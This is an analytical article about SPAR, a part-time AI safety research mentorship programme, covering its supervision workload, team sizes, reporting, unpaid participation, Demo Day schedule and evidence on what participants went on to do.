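People can also reach a high weekly total of hours by joining more than one project. In 2025, a SPAR organiser would contact anyone whose accepted projects came to more than 30 hours a week, to make sure they could sustain that workload.

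### Meetings and supervision

Mentors decide how to run their projects, but SPAR said in 2025 that it generally expected teams to meet every week and each mentee to also meet the mentor every week or two. It also expected everyone to keep in touch between meetings on a platform such as Slack or Signal and to use a system for tracking tasks.

Meetings take up a large share of the time of mentees who work few hours. If the team meeting lasts an hour and the mentor meeting half an hour, a mentee who works 5 hours a week has 3.5 left for research. Someone who works 20 hours has 18.5 left, more than five times as many.

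Each mentee also gets less supervision as teams grow. Suppose a mentor has four hours a week and spends one on the team meeting. With two mentees, each gets an hour and a half of the remaining time, enough to go through code or a draft in detail. With six, each gets half an hour, including the time the mentor spends reading any drafts. Mentees in a larger team can make up for some of this by helping one another, particularly if a few have done research before.

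In 2025, a SPAR project could have as few as one mentee, and there was no strict upper limit on the number. SPAR asked mentors to commit in their proposals to a level of involvement, and advised them not to take on more mentees than they could supervise at that level.

An average like the one for Fall 2025, nearly four mentees per project, can hide very large teams. SPAR (2025) named the mentors and mentees of 43 projects on its web page for the Demo Day of May 2025, which makes it possible to count the members of each team:

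| Mentees on the project | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 17 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 |

Projects had just over four mentees on average, but the median was three. Two projects, each with two mentors, had almost a quarter of all the places. One of them, on values in collective intelligence systems, had 24 mentees. If its mentors had split the mentees between them and met each one for half an hour a fortnight, the meetings would have taken each mentor three hours a week. Even at five hours a week each, 24 mentees would supply 120 hours of work, which is above the range of 5 to 100 hours a week that SPAR gave for a whole project in 2025.

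Mentees on a large team can still get individual attention. Noah, who was on the project with 17 mentees, wrote in a testimonial for SPAR that his mentor made time for one-to-one meetings even while starting a new job. However, SPAR chose which testimonials to publish, and the other 16 mentees may have had a different experience.

The page names about 165 different people, twelve of whom were on more than one project. That fits the figure of more than 160 researchers in *Attend SPAR's virtual demo day* (2025). If Kairos was counting from Spring 2025 when it claimed fivefold growth, that round would have had only about a hundred mentees, well below the number on the page. Kairos may instead have been comparing Fall 2026 with the last round before it took over.

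### How SPAR checks on progress

SPAR required a midterm and a final report from each project in Spring 2025 so that mentors and mentees would have something to show for their work. The poster session was optional. The reports predate Kairos. In Spring 2024, teams had to submit a midterm report by 12 April and a final one by 31 May, and SPAR collected feedback at both points.

By Spring 2026, SPAR was asking mentees for "regular written reports", but it didn't publish how often they were due. If they came more often than the old midterm report, SPAR could catch problems sooner. Before, a team that got stuck in the third week of a 14-week round might not have had to report anything for a month. But reports help only if someone reads them and steps in, and Kairos had a team of three at the start of 2026 for more than 130 projects. The mentor was probably the main check on whether a project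 was going well, and SPAR would have been most useful when the mentor was the problem.

SPAR offers some help beyond the project team. In autumn 2025, Kairos' *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* advert described a job running technical and policy workshops, writing guides to research practice and meeting participants individually. The contractor would also help organise social events, including meetups in London, Boston, New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most mentees live too far away to attend the meetups, since the Fall 2025 round had people in 55 countries.

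### Who can afford to take part

SPAR paid neither mentors nor mentees in 2025. Mentees almost certainly remained unpaid in Spring 2026, because Kairos was still only considering stipends when it advertised for a Head of SPAR later that year. SPAR does cover research costs, and projects in Spring 2026 could apply for grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing power and access to commercial AI models. These grants let teams run experiments that their members couldn't afford themselves, but they don't replace the income of anyone who takes time off work.

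Full-time programmes do pay. Larkin lists $1,250 a week at MATS, £15,000 for 13 weeks at LASR Labs and $8,400 a month at the Astra Fellowship. Fellows must work full time for three to five months, and Astra and LASR Labs also require them to be in Berkeley and London respectively. SPAR is open to people who can't do that, such as engineers who need to keep a permanent job, students in the middle of a degree and parents who can't move abroad.

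Someone who works a second job to pay the rent, or looks after a relative in the evenings, can't easily find even five hours a week for unpaid research. They may also be less likely to be selected, since a mentor choosing between two equally good applicants has a reason to prefer the one who can offer 20 hours. SPAR doesn't appear to publish figures on mentees' incomes or other commitments, so the number of people it loses this way is unknown.

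If SPAR paid mentees $25 an hour, the lowest rate in the contractor advert, a mentee who worked ten hours a week for 13 weeks would earn $3,250, and a round with 400 mentees would cost $1.3 million. Four such rounds would use about a tenth of the $50 million that Kairos has announced for two years, though that money also has to cover its other programmes. Stipends would probably attract even more applications, and Kairos might get better research for the same money by hiring research managers. But stipends would do more to help people who would otherwise have to turn down paid work to take part.

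### Demo Day

The Fall 2025 teams presented their work on Saturday 13 December, a week before the last official day of research. The event was in Gather Town, an online space where people move a character around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, gave the following schedule in Pacific time:

- 8:00: the space opens for networking
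- 9:00 to 10:30: poster presentations
- 10:30 to 11:30: lightning talks, which are very short presentations
- 11:30 to 12:00: a career fair for SPAR participants only, alongside small discussion groups
- 12:00 to 13:00: the career fair opens to the public
- 13:00: prizes

Topaz and colleagues advertised more than 90 projects. A visitor who spent five minutes at each poster could see only 18 in the time available, so most teams had to attract people with a title or a well-known mentor. An hour of talks split evenly among the projects would have given each about 40 seconds, so most teams can't have given a talk. The schedule suited people in the Americas and Europe best. In Delhi, the posters began at 10:30 p.m. and the prizes came at 2:30 a.m.

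At the May 2025 event, SPAR offered poster prizes of $2,000 for first place and $1,000 each for second and third, and lightning talk prizes of $2,000 for first place and $1,000 for second. The career fair probably matters more to most mentees than the prizes. In December it included METR, which tests what AI models can do; the funder Coefficient Giving; and MATS, where a mentee might apply next.

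### What happens afterwards

SPAR reports that many teams keep working together after the round ends. Some mentors invite mentees back for another project or hire them. In 2025, SPAR suggested that teams with an ongoing project could use the next round to recruit new members. Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri did something similar in Spring 2026. They proposed a benchmark of how well AI agents understand their own situation, which built on a project they had begun with other mentees.

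Most projects seem to reach Demo Day. SPAR listed 46 projects for Spring 2025, and 43 were on the Demo Day page. The page can't be used to count the mentees who dropped out, because SPAR may have taken the mentee names on it from its list at the start of the round. Comparing project counts doesn't work for Fall 2025, when Demo Day had more projects than the 80 Kairos counted for the round, possibly because one listing can produce several pieces of work. Curt Tigges' Spring 2025 listing, for instance, was called "Various mechanistic interpretability projects".

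SPAR says that most projects lead to "published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors". A preprint is a paper that researchers post online without waiting for outside experts to review and approve it. SPAR also says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, have accepted research from the programme. It doesn't say how many papers were accepted, or whether they were in the main conference or in workshops, which are usually easier to get into.

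At least one version of this claim is doubtful. SPAR's May 2025 Demo Day page attributed acceptances at both conferences to projects from that spring's round, which had started in February, but NeurIPS normally announces its main decisions in September. SPAR may have meant projects from earlier rounds, which is how it worded the claim in December, or it may have updated the page later.

The evidence on jobs is mostly anecdotal. SPAR says its research has led to full-time job offers, and Kairos wrote in the contractor advert that it had helped "dozens" of people into AI safety roles, without separating SPAR from its other programmes. Greta, a mentee in Spring 2025, credited SPAR with helping her get an offer for an AI safety role at Google. The offer came before she had finished the round, so she must have been a strong candidate already.

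The participant lists are a more independent check. At least five of the roughly 165 mentees from Spring 2025 share a name with a mentor in Spring 2026, including Juan Vazquez, who listed Arb Research as his affiliation, and Xavier Poncini, who listed Simplex. If they are the same people, they qualified as SPAR mentors within seven months of finishing as mentees, though some may have been nearly qualified when they started. Ten of the 41 mentors from Spring 2025 also returned as mentors a year later, which they had little reason to do unless they found the mentees useful or enjoyed supervising them.

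SPAR and Kairos don't appear to have published a survey of how many SPAR mentees finish, publish or later work in the field. Such a survey alone wouldn't show how much SPAR contributed, because mentors choose the applicants who look most likely to succeed. Kairos could get a better estimate by also tracking the applicants whom mentors interviewed but rejected.
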